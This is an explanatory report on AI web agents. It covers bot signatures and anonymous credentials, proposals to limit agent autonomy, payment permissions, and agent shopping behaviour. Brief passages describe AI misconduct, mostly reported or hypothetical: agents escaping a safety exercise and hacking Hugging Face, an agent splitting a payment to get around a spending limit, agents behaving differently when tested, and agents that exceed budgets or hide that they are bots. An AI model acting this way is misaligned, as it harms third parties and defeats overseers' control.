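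Even a confidential identity system creates privacy risks. Thieves could steal the records, and people may be less willing to report wrongdoing if they think someone could identify them. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

Alissa Cooper questioned whether site operators cared who ran a bot, because she thought identity was a poor proxy for good behaviour. A bot can overload a site even if a famous company runs it, and an unknown researcher's bot can behave well. Supporters of signatures can reply that a site must be able to recognise a bot before it can track that bot's behaviour. However, Mark Nottingham, who presented the original motivation for the work, noted that because reputations build up over time, they could concentrate bot traffic in a few companies.

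Gillmor feared that evasion would continue anyway and that the net effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". To sign, an operator needs only a key and a web page. Meunier and Major argue that signing helps small operators, because dedicated IP addresses are expensive. Persuading sites to trust the key is harder. OpenAI can expect websites to recognise its name, while a new company may have to apply to each large CDN for a place on its list.

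Signing is voluntary, and the draft states that a missing signature is no evidence of bad intent. Sites can still treat unsigned visitors worse. If the large CDNs did so by default, signing would become nearly compulsory without any standards body requiring it.

Mistakes in a widely used system can last a long time. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. The protocol doesn't verify those routes, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. This is a good reason to settle the privacy questions before most sites depend on signatures.

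### Anonymous bot authentication

Rescorla came back with an alternative. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system in which a site learns that a bot belongs to an approved group but not which member it is. It works in four steps:

1. The bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks that the bot meets its published policy, which might require the operator to be a registered company or pay $100, and issues an endorsement.
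2. At a new site, the bot uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It proves that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor and hasn't already used it at this site in the current period.
3. The site issues a credential that allows a certain number of requests.
4. The bot uses the credential until it reaches the limit. The site can't connect one authenticated visit to another or work out which bot made them.

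A separate service, such as a CDN, can handle the site's part. Each bot is hidden among the others its anchor has endorsed, so an anchor with 10,000 bots offers much better privacy than one with three.

The system deals directly with the problem Rescorla wanted the group to address. Suppose a site allows each credential 1,000 requests a day. A scraper would need 1,000 endorsements to fetch a million pages a day. These would cost $100,000 if the anchor charged $100 each, but only $1,000 if it charged $1. How well the limit works therefore depends on the anchor's checks and fees.

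This privacy means sites lose any control that depends on recognising an individual bot. They can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what one bot has done. If a bot from a good anchor misbehaves within its limit, the site can tolerate it or stop accepting that anchor, which would also shut out every other bot the anchor endorsed. Rescorla and Barnes add that some patterns of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, become harder to detect.

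The protection also has gaps. A site may still recognise a bot by its IP address or its behaviour. An anchor could secretly use a different key for each bot, so that the key would reveal which bot was visiting. The draft warns that the system has not yet had much security analysis.

Anonymous credentials might suit the Consumer Reports bot, which only reads pages, but they wouldn't have helped the hotel find Maria. A sensible compromise might be to let agents read public pages anonymously, within limits, and to require a responsible party when they book, pay or post. The hotel could do this by asking for a login only when an agent books.

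Sites might not accept this compromise. A shop that doesn't want anyone to compare its prices can refuse all anonymous credentials and admit only the companies it likes. The proposal may not spread power much either. Bot operators would prefer a few widely accepted anchors to hundreds of obscure ones, and a large CDN could run its own anchor.

The working group is considering both approaches. At a meeting in April 2026, it heard Rescorla's idea and discussed use cases again, according to an agenda from the IETF (2026). In July the IETF gave each draft 40 minutes. Only the signature draft has since become a working group document, five months after the group's target date for submitting a finished standard.

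### Who signs requests today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that in 2025 only one of the 30 agents it covered, ChatGPT's, signed its requests. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Six used browser names like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

Google has since started signing its agent's requests. Google (2026) introduced the name Google-Agent in March and published instructions for checking its signatures in May. But Google signs only some of the agent's requests, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, so a site that rejected every unsigned request would turn away some genuine Google agents. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well.

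Companies that rent out browsers for agents also sign requests. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, the first group in Cloudflare's signed agents programme, which opened in August 2025, consisted of ChatGPT's agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the browser providers Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase supplies browsers to many AI applications, so its signature may tell a site only which company hosted the browser. To find the user, a victim might have to ask Browserbase which application was involved, then ask that application's operator which customer was using it.

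Websites also need to check the signatures. Google reports that major CDNs and bot-detection services can do this. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek built their own check for ChatGPT's agent and ran into small errors, such as an extra pair of quotation marks that made a genuine signature fail. They found the errors by comparing their results with those from Cloudflare's software. Most small sites will probably leave the checking to their CDN.

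Much agent traffic is probably still unsigned. Muse, the largest source of agent traffic in HUMAN Security's data, doesn't identify itself while browsing, according to Amazon. Wang and colleagues consider voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective because some browsing agents don't identify themselves. Such systems can't find every agent, but signatures can protect honest operators from impersonation even when only some of them sign.

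A site may be more willing to admit an operator's agent if it can verify the agent's signature, but a signature also makes the agent easy to block, as would the honest label that Perplexity avoided. Lee notes that Cloudflare always gives its own signed browser service a bot score of 1, the most bot-like score. If an operator's agents already pass for people, signing would identify them as bots.

### What would show that identification reduces harm

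There seem to be no published studies of whether identifying agents reduces harm. Comparing signed and unsigned traffic would not be enough. If signed agents caused fewer complaints per visit, the difference might only mean that careful operators are more likely to sign.

A CDN could run a better test by recruiting a few hundred similar shops and randomly choosing half to require a signature and an OAuth token from any agent that places an order. Over six months, researchers would count fraudulent and mistaken orders in both groups. They would also record how often shops identified who was responsible, how long that took and whether the shops got their money back.

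Some agents would probably respond by posing as people or moving to shops without the requirement. The researchers would need to count bad orders from all visitors, not only from known agents, and check whether bad orders rose at nearby competitors outside the trial. They should also count the honest customers who gave up because their agent couldn't sign. If shops recovered more money but bad orders were just as common, identification would be compensating victims without deterring anyone.

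A cheaper study could test whether operators answer for their agents. With the permission of a few websites, researchers could have each major agent make a harmless mistake, such as a duplicate booking on a test page. The site would report the mistake to the operator named in the signature. The researchers would record how many operators replied, how long they took, and whether they could find the session and undo the mistake.

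## The view that agents should be kept off the open internet until they are safer

Identifying agents might help the hotel recover its losses after Maria's agent has booked 30 rooms, but it doesn't help the travellers who slept elsewhere because the hotel looked full. They never agreed to deal with an agent and may never learn that one was involved. Some researchers, companies and legislators therefore want limits that apply before an agent acts. Few would remove every agent from the internet. They disagree about whether to limit an agent's autonomy, the markets it trades in, the behaviour of its model, or which models anyone may build.

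### The case for limits in advance

The person who sends an agent benefits when it works, but other people often bear the losses when it fails. Suppose letting an agent act without approval saves its user $2 per task, and one task in 10,000 costs a stranger $50,000. The average loss is $5 per task, more than the user saves, but the user still gains because the stranger bears it. Courts could correct this by making users or operators pay, but only if the stranger can identify them, prove the case and collect the money.

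Some acts also can't be undone. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but there is no way to make a leaked file confidential again once strangers have copied it. People often can't step in fast enough to prevent the damage. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

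Better agents may not solve the problem on their own, because although they make fewer mistakes per task, people trust them with longer tasks and more valuable accounts. Supporters of limits cite incidents such as one reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

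### Five levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Hugging Face, calls for a limit on autonomy. It argues that the more control people give up to an agent, the more risks arise, and it divides systems into five levels of autonomy. The invoice examples below are illustrative.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example with an invoice |
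|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | It summarises the invoice |
| Router | Which of two or more set paths to follow | What happens on each path | It sorts invoices from complaints |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the tools can do | It looks up the matching order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | It keeps working until it has dealt with the invoice |
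| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing, in the extreme case | It writes its own payment program |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only systems at the last level, which they define as those that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. Most agents that browse and shop today are at the fourth level, so this proposal would allow them.

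Risk rises with autonomy partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. At lower levels of autonomy, a person or a fixed program is more likely to catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, which they sorted by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their general claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the danger jumps when an agent starts writing code. Maria's agent made 30 bookings without writing any code. A coding agent that writes and runs programs on an isolated computer may harm nobody. On the internet, the accounts and services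 an agent can reach probably matter more than whether it writes code.

### Agent markets with a boundary

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The boundary of such an economy is permeable to the extent that it and the ordinary economy affect each other. If the boundary is fully permeable, the agents are taking part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen by default.

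They suggest partial insulation, for example by giving agents their own currency and having people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. They don't propose sealing the boundary completely, since "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". An agent that can trade only with other agents can't book its user a real hotel room.

Suppose a company buys its agent 1,000 credits a month, worth $1,000, to pay other agents for data and computing. A fault that makes the agent overpay can waste the credits but can't empty the company's bank account. The sellers can't exchange the credits for dollars until someone approves, which gives the company time to object. The company could still lose the whole $1,000, and a business that depends on selling to agents could still fail if their market collapsed. This protection also weakens as more of the economy moves into the credit system.

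No single company can create this boundary. If most shops accept only agent credits but one large shop also lets agents pay by card, agents can spend ordinary money there. Each shop has a reason to make that exception, because it would win the agents' business. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat the boundary's permeability as a collective action problem. They expect it to differ by sector, with agents for high-risk work perhaps having to pass tests in a sealed environment first.

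### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment, which sets limits on how its own models behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026).

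Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This is the code's most important rule for everyday agents. Suppose a company lets its agent pay invoices of up to $1,000, and one arrives for $1,200. The agent could get around the limit by making two payments of $600, but under the code it should leave the invoice unpaid and tell someone.

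This rule is useful because an agent that pursues a goal persistently may treat a limit as another obstacle. But it helps only where someone has set a limit. If nobody told Maria's agent to make at most one booking, it broke no rule by making 30. Training also may not produce the behaviour that a written code describes. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

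### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most restrictive version of this view is a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. They summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The bill mainly concerns AI that could escape human control or disempower humanity, but several parts would affect ordinary agents.

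The bill's broadest provision bans "precursor" traits, which could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' own press release attributed both abilities to today's models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading seems fair on this point.

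The ban would apply to the model, regardless of what the agent does with it. An assistant that only drafts emails would be illegal if it ran on a leading model with one of these traits, while an agent on an older, weaker model could keep spending its user's money without approval. For someone mainly worried about mistaken bookings and payments, the bill is too broad in some ways and too narrow in others. The word "possess" could also make it illegal to keep a downloaded copy of a capable open model.

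Other parts of the bill would affect agents less directly. New advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), so an operator might have to wait before giving its agent a better model. The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

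Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, and Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would mostly affect AI companies' research, and probably not shopping and booking agents.

A bipartisan bill from July would let agents keep operating but require a way to stop them. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. A shutdown would stop an agent from continuing to cause harm, but it would come too late to prevent harm from actions that take only a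 second, such as a payment.

### Paying an invoice under four levels of permission

Users of agents can also set their own limits. Suppose a company receives 200 invoices a month and pays its staff $30 an hour. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Permission | What the agent does | What the limit prevents | Staff time per invoice | Staff cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Compares the invoice with the order and reports any mismatch | The agent can't change records or move money | 5 minutes | $500 |
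| Draft | Also fills in a payment form, which an employee submits | The agent can't pay, even if an outsider takes control of it | 2 minutes | $200 |
| Act with approval | Pays after an employee approves | Payments that the employee recognises as wrong | 30 seconds | $50 |
| Act freely | Pays when it judges the invoice to be correct | Nothing in advance, apart from the bank's own limits | None | $0 |

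To the employee, an agent that only drafts payments looks similar to one that makes them with approval, but only the second has access to the payment system. Its safety therefore depends on the software that holds each payment until someone approves it.

Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for $1,200 and changes the bank account number. Under read-only permission, an employee types in the number and has a chance to notice the change. Under the draft setting, the agent has already filled in the number, and the employee may only glance at it. If an approval prompt shows just the supplier's name and the amount, the employee can't catch the change. The prompt should therefore point out that the account is new. If the agent acts freely and misses the change, the money is sent immediately.

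In this example, moving the agent from read-only access to acting with approval saves $450 a month, while removing the approval step saves only another $50. Approval is well worth keeping for this company, because a single lost payment of $1,200 would cancel two years of that extra $50 a month.

The result is different for small, frequent payments. If an agent buys 10,000 web pages at one cent each, it spends $100, but a person who takes 30 seconds to approve each purchase would need 83 hours. Approving a $100 budget once makes more sense.

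Approval also protects the user better than it protects outsiders. The employee has good reason to check where the company's money goes, but less reason to check whether the agent is overloading a supplier's website. To protect outsiders, an operator would need to set limits that users can't override, such as a maximum number of bookings per evening.

### Open models and tired users

Anyone can download an openly released model and run an agent without such limits, and websites can't reliably keep these agents out. Supporters of limits can reply that most agent traffic comes from a few large companies, led by Meta, so rules for those companies could prevent many accidents. Banks can also delay suspicious payments, whichever model the agent uses. But criminals will choose the least restricted agents, so limits on mainstream agents will do much less to prevent deliberate misuse.

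Tired users may also accept approval prompts without reading them, so it is best to ask less often. The company could let its agent pay known suppliers up to $500 and require approval only for larger amounts or new bank details. If that left ten prompts a month instead of 200, the employee could spend several minutes on each. The payment software, not the agent, should apply these rules, because an agent that has misread an invoice may also misjudge whether the payment is risky.

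### The cost of waiting and the limits of tests

Delay would hurt people whom agents could help now. Mitchell and colleagues themselves give the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases. Operators also learn from mistakes in real use, so they would learn more slowly if agents stayed in the laboratory. These are good reasons to limit particular actions instead of banning agents entirely, since an agent limited to reading and drafting still provides much of the benefit.

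They are also reasons to decide in advance when a restriction will end. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

Waiting until agents are safer requires a way to tell when they are, and tests give weaker assurance than they might seem to. If an agent completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Based on Meta's figures, about 2.5 million people use its Muse on a given day. If each gave it one task, that error rate would mean about 750 serious errors a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need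 about three million tasks without a serious error.

Results from testing agents in isolation would apply only to tasks like those in the test. A copy of a shopping site may lack the broken pages and hostile text that agents meet on real sites, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

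A staged release would reduce these problems. An agent could start on copies of websites, then move to real sites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a spending limit of perhaps $20 per task. It would get wider access only if its error rate stayed low at each stage. The acceptable rate should be much lower for bank transfers than for restaurant bookings, which diners can usually cancel.

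## What agents change in buying, selling and paying

Supporters of open access expect AI agents to save shoppers money by comparing more products than a person would. Others expect agents to choose badly, strengthen a few large companies or help sellers keep prices high. Most of the evidence comes from economic theory and simulated shops because agents still make few real purchases. They placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026).

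### Sales that agents complete

Many figures on AI shopping count people who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy for themselves. Adobe (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI services were 91% higher on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, and were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase. But Adobe counts people who click a link, and someone who has already discussed headphones with a chatbot may be close to buying them anyway.

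Forecasts use even broader categories. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, predicted $75.8 billion of "AI-driven" sales for the week of Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). That is about a fifth of the $357 billion it expected shoppers to spend in total, according to Hale's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026). The forecast share is more than a thousand times the one order in 6,150 (0.016%) that agents placed. Both figures could be right, because AI can influence a purchase without placing the order.

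Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, by Adobe's count. If agents' share of spending matched their share of orders, one in 6,150, they spent about $2.1 million. This estimate is rough, since agents' orders may be larger or smaller than average. Their share of orders is less than a tenth of their 0.2% share of visitors in Packer's data. Many agents probably browse without buying, though the two samples differ.

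Meta's Muse has a large share of this small market. It placed 53% of agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud prevention company, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

Buying inside a chatbot has had a difficult start. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026 it shifted its focus to helping people find products and let merchants use their own checkouts. A Walmart executive said shoppers had been about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site.

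### Cheaper searching and bargaining

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that using a market has costs beyond the price of the goods. Buyers also have to find out prices, negotiate, agree on a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

Suppose a shopper values her time at $20 an hour and needs six minutes to check another shop. Each check costs her $2, so she should stop once she expects the next one to save her less than that. An agent that can check a shop for two cents should check many more shops. If many shoppers used such agents, a shop that charged more than its rivals would lose more customers.

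Agents could also bargain where people don't bother. People often settle early because their time is scarce, but an agent looking for a holiday rental can negotiate with 20 landlords at once and start a year ahead. Landlords can use agents too, and the side with the better agent may get the better deal. Shahidi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which language models negotiated prices with each other. The outcome depended heavily on which model each side used, and some agents exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable deals.

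The clearest losers would be companies that profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage, and an agent could work out the cheapest one from their past bills.

Economists have made similar predictions before. Shopping bots, or shopbots, began comparing prices in the 1990s. BargainFinder, which searched for CDs, launched in 1995, and scores of others followed, according to Kephart and Greenwald (2001). Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops selling the same product, because customers would go to the cheapest. This mostly did not happen, according to Shahidi and colleagues.

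One possible reason is that searching still takes people's time, which becomes more valuable as they grow richer. Agents would remove that obstacle, but sellers can also avoid competing on price by hiding fees until the last page or making their products hard to compare. Better matching can also raise prices. If an agent finds the one jacket that fits its user's tastes exactly, the user has less reason to buy a cheaper one, so the seller can charge more.

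An agent may also reveal too much. If it tells a shop that its user will pay up to $150 and needs delivery by Friday, the shop has little reason to offer $120, so a good agent would not disclose the maximum.

Requests that take little effort to send can also clog a market. AI has made it easy to write job applications, and employers now receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Sellers who give personal quotes could have the same problem if every shopper's agent asked for 50 quotes. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a financial interest in how agents reach shops.

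### What shopping agents choose

Agents can push prices down only if they choose well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Each purchase earned the customer a score:

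utility = V × F − P

V is what the customer would pay for a suitable order, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the requested items. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating, so V is $22. Ordering the dish for $10 scores $12 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and minus $10 if it doesn't.

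GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the search tool supplied the three best matches. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading commercial models still did better than a rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring the other requirements.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain part of its drop. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. These results count against the theory that agents help customers by considering more options.

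The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. A business in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. Fake awards and reviews also influenced some models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels in a mock online shop and estimated how much each change affected what an agent bought. The table shows the results for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

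| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise its rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models more often chose cheaper and better-rated products, but a product's position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right of the page, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain list instead of a page, and telling them to ignore it did little to reduce the effect.

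Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The new description had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of cases, but the gains in the rest were large, up to 23.6 percentage points of market share for a phone cover.

The evidence on later models is mixed. A poster from the same project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and describes the same kinds of bias. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an experiment, found that a hotel's position had almost no effect on most models' recommendations. The exception was the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 percentage points.

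*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) makes the most useful comparison because it measures agents against human shoppers. Across 7,000 sessions with five models, the agents searched more widely than people, and a low ranking deterred them less. They tended to skip products in the middle of a list, but more reasoning reduced this bias in their final choices.

Position bias therefore seems to be a smaller problem for agents that spend more effort on each choice. These later studies mostly tested lists, so they are weaker evidence about offers that arrive one at a time. An operator could probably reduce the first-offer bias by having its software collect several offers and shuffle them before the model reads any.

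### When software sets the prices

Sellers can also use software to set prices. In *Shopbots and Pricebots* (1999), Greenwald and Kephart modelled a market in which some buyers use a shopbot to find the lowest price and the rest pick a seller at random. A seller can charge a low price to win the first group or a high price to earn more from the second. No set of fixed prices is stable, because some seller can always do better by changing its price. In equilibrium, each seller varies its price at random within a range.

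It follows from their result that the average price buyers pay is:

average price = c + w × (v − c)

Here c is the cost of the product, v is the most that buyers will pay, and w is the share of buyers who don't compare prices. Suppose the product costs $50 to make and buyers will pay up to $100. If 25% of buyers don't compare prices, the average price is $62.50. If agents reduce that share to 10%, the average price falls to $55.

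This hopeful case assumes that sellers set their prices as the theory predicts. Greenwald and Kephart also simulated five sellers using simpler pricing software in a market where a quarter of buyers didn't compare prices. The table converts their results to the same $50 cost and $100 limit.

| How each seller sets its price | What happens | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as in the equilibrium | Prices vary between about $53 and $100 | About $63 |
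| At the most profitable level, assuming rivals won't react | Sellers undercut each other down to about $53, then jump back to near $100 and start again | About $76 |
| By moving in one direction until profit falls, then reversing | Prices climb and stay near $100 | About $92 |

The sellers in the last row don't communicate or even know each other's prices. Their prices still rise, because a small price cut often fails to undercut the cheapest rival. When that happens, the seller's profit falls and its software starts raising the price instead, which lets the rival raise its price too. Economists call this tacit collusion, and Greenwald and Kephart note that it isn't illegal, because the sellers never make an agreement.

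It is also fragile. When Greenwald and Kephart added a seller that used the second rule, that seller took much of the other sellers' profit. High prices are therefore more likely to last where a few sellers use similar software and newcomers struggle to enter.

Language models can also keep prices high. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. Prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to collude, and small changes in the models' instructions affected how much prices rose.

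The results of such models depend on their assumptions about how shoppers behave. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) assumes that a product's position affects an agent's choice about eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price. If position affects newer agents' choices less, as Wadi and Ma found, that assumption is too pessimistic. All of this evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show that agents have raised prices in real shops.

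Greenwald and Kephart also anticipated the current dispute over websites charging agents. They expected sellers' bots to flood shopbots with requests for rivals' prices, and thought shopbots would start charging for the information. Sellers might then charge the shopbots. Greenwald and Kephart reasoned that advertising couldn't pay for this traffic because it doesn't influence software. Some websites now want to charge agents for the same reason.

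### An agent's purchase from mandate to dispute

Suppose a shopper wants black headphones for under $150 by Friday. With the newer payment systems, an agent could buy them as follows:

1. The shopper approves a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy, the most it may spend and when the permission expires.
2. The agent searches several shops and asks for offers. One shop offers a pair for $129 plus $8 for delivery, and states its return policy.
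3. The shopper approves that basket. Alternatively, the mandate may allow the agent to buy anything that meets its terms.
4. A payment company issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits. The agent passes it to the shop.
5. The shop charges $137, confirms the order and sends the headphones.
6. If something goes wrong, the shopper complains to the shop or the bank. They can compare the mandate, the offer and the order to find out who made the mistake.

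The main protocols cover different parts of this process.

| System | Main purpose | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proving what the user authorised | Signed mandates that record the user's instructions and the approved basket |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Connecting an assistant to a shop's checkout | A token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time |
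| Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Trusted Agent Protocol | Helping shops recognise approved agents and take card payments from them | Signed requests, and card tokens with spending controls |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Letting registered agents pay by card | Tokens tied to a particular agent and the user's permission |

These systems can work together. For example, AP2 could record the user's permission for a payment that goes through Mastercard. Mastercard was one of more than 60 organisations that helped Google develop AP2, according to Bansal and colleagues. In January 2026, Google also launched a separate protocol for the earlier stages of shopping. x402 is unlike any of these four and mostly suits tiny payments for data and software.

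AP2 should be the most useful in a dispute over what the shopper wanted, because it keeps a signed record of the instructions. ACP's token limits the damage an agent can do, but it provides less evidence of whether the shopper asked for black or white headphones. For any card payment, the card network's rules also help decide whether the shop or the bank bears a disputed charge.

A mandate only helps if someone enforces it. A single-use payment token would have stopped Maria's agent from paying for 29 extra hotel rooms, but a hotel that takes bookings without payment would have accepted all 29 bookings.

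### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

If an agent buys white headphones instead of black ones, the shopper will probably have to pay for them unless the shop accepts returns. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews it. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make with a seller's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. But it refers to mistakes by the individual, and a court might not extend it to mistakes by the individual's agent. The appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* called an agent the customer's tool, which also suggests that the shopper is responsible for the purchase, although that case was about hacking law.

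Shoppers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. US federal law gives no such general right. The European rule has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates, so it wouldn't have helped Maria.

Card protections mainly cover theft and sellers' mistakes. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but this doesn't apply to use the cardholder permitted. Cardholders can also dispute a charge if the goods never arrive or aren't what the seller agreed to supply. A shopper who let an agent use the card may therefore be unable to get a refund if the agent chose badly. The shopper would have a stronger case if the agent had exceeded a signed $150 limit, although the shop could reply that it accepted a valid token.

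A seller is normally responsible for its own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

It is less clear when the operator of a shopper's agent has to pay. Shahidi and colleagues describe it as contested whether courts should hold someone responsible only for carelessness or make the companies that build or deploy agents pay regardless of fault. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software, but it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for the price of unwanted headphones.

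Operators could cover these losses themselves. If an agent makes one bad purchase in 500 and each mistake costs $40 to fix, a guarantee would cost eight cents per purchase. That seems affordable, and it would give the operator a reason to reduce mistakes. The operator would need to exclude claims from customers who had only changed their minds.

### Who could gain market power

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that shoppers bring with them and agents that shops provide, which they compare to rented bowling shoes. A shop's own agent is convenient and may know more about the products, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. An independent agent can compare rival shops if those shops give it access.

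The operator of a popular independent agent could become powerful instead. Suppose an agent saves its users $5 on a $100 purchase by finding better offers, and its operator charges shops a commission of 8%. If half of a shop's orders come through the agent, the commission averages about $4 per order across all its orders. If the shop raises its price by $4 for everyone, the agent's users keep only $1 of the $5, and people who shop for themselves pay $4 more. Competition between operators could lower the commission, but shops can't easily refuse an agent that brings them half their orders.

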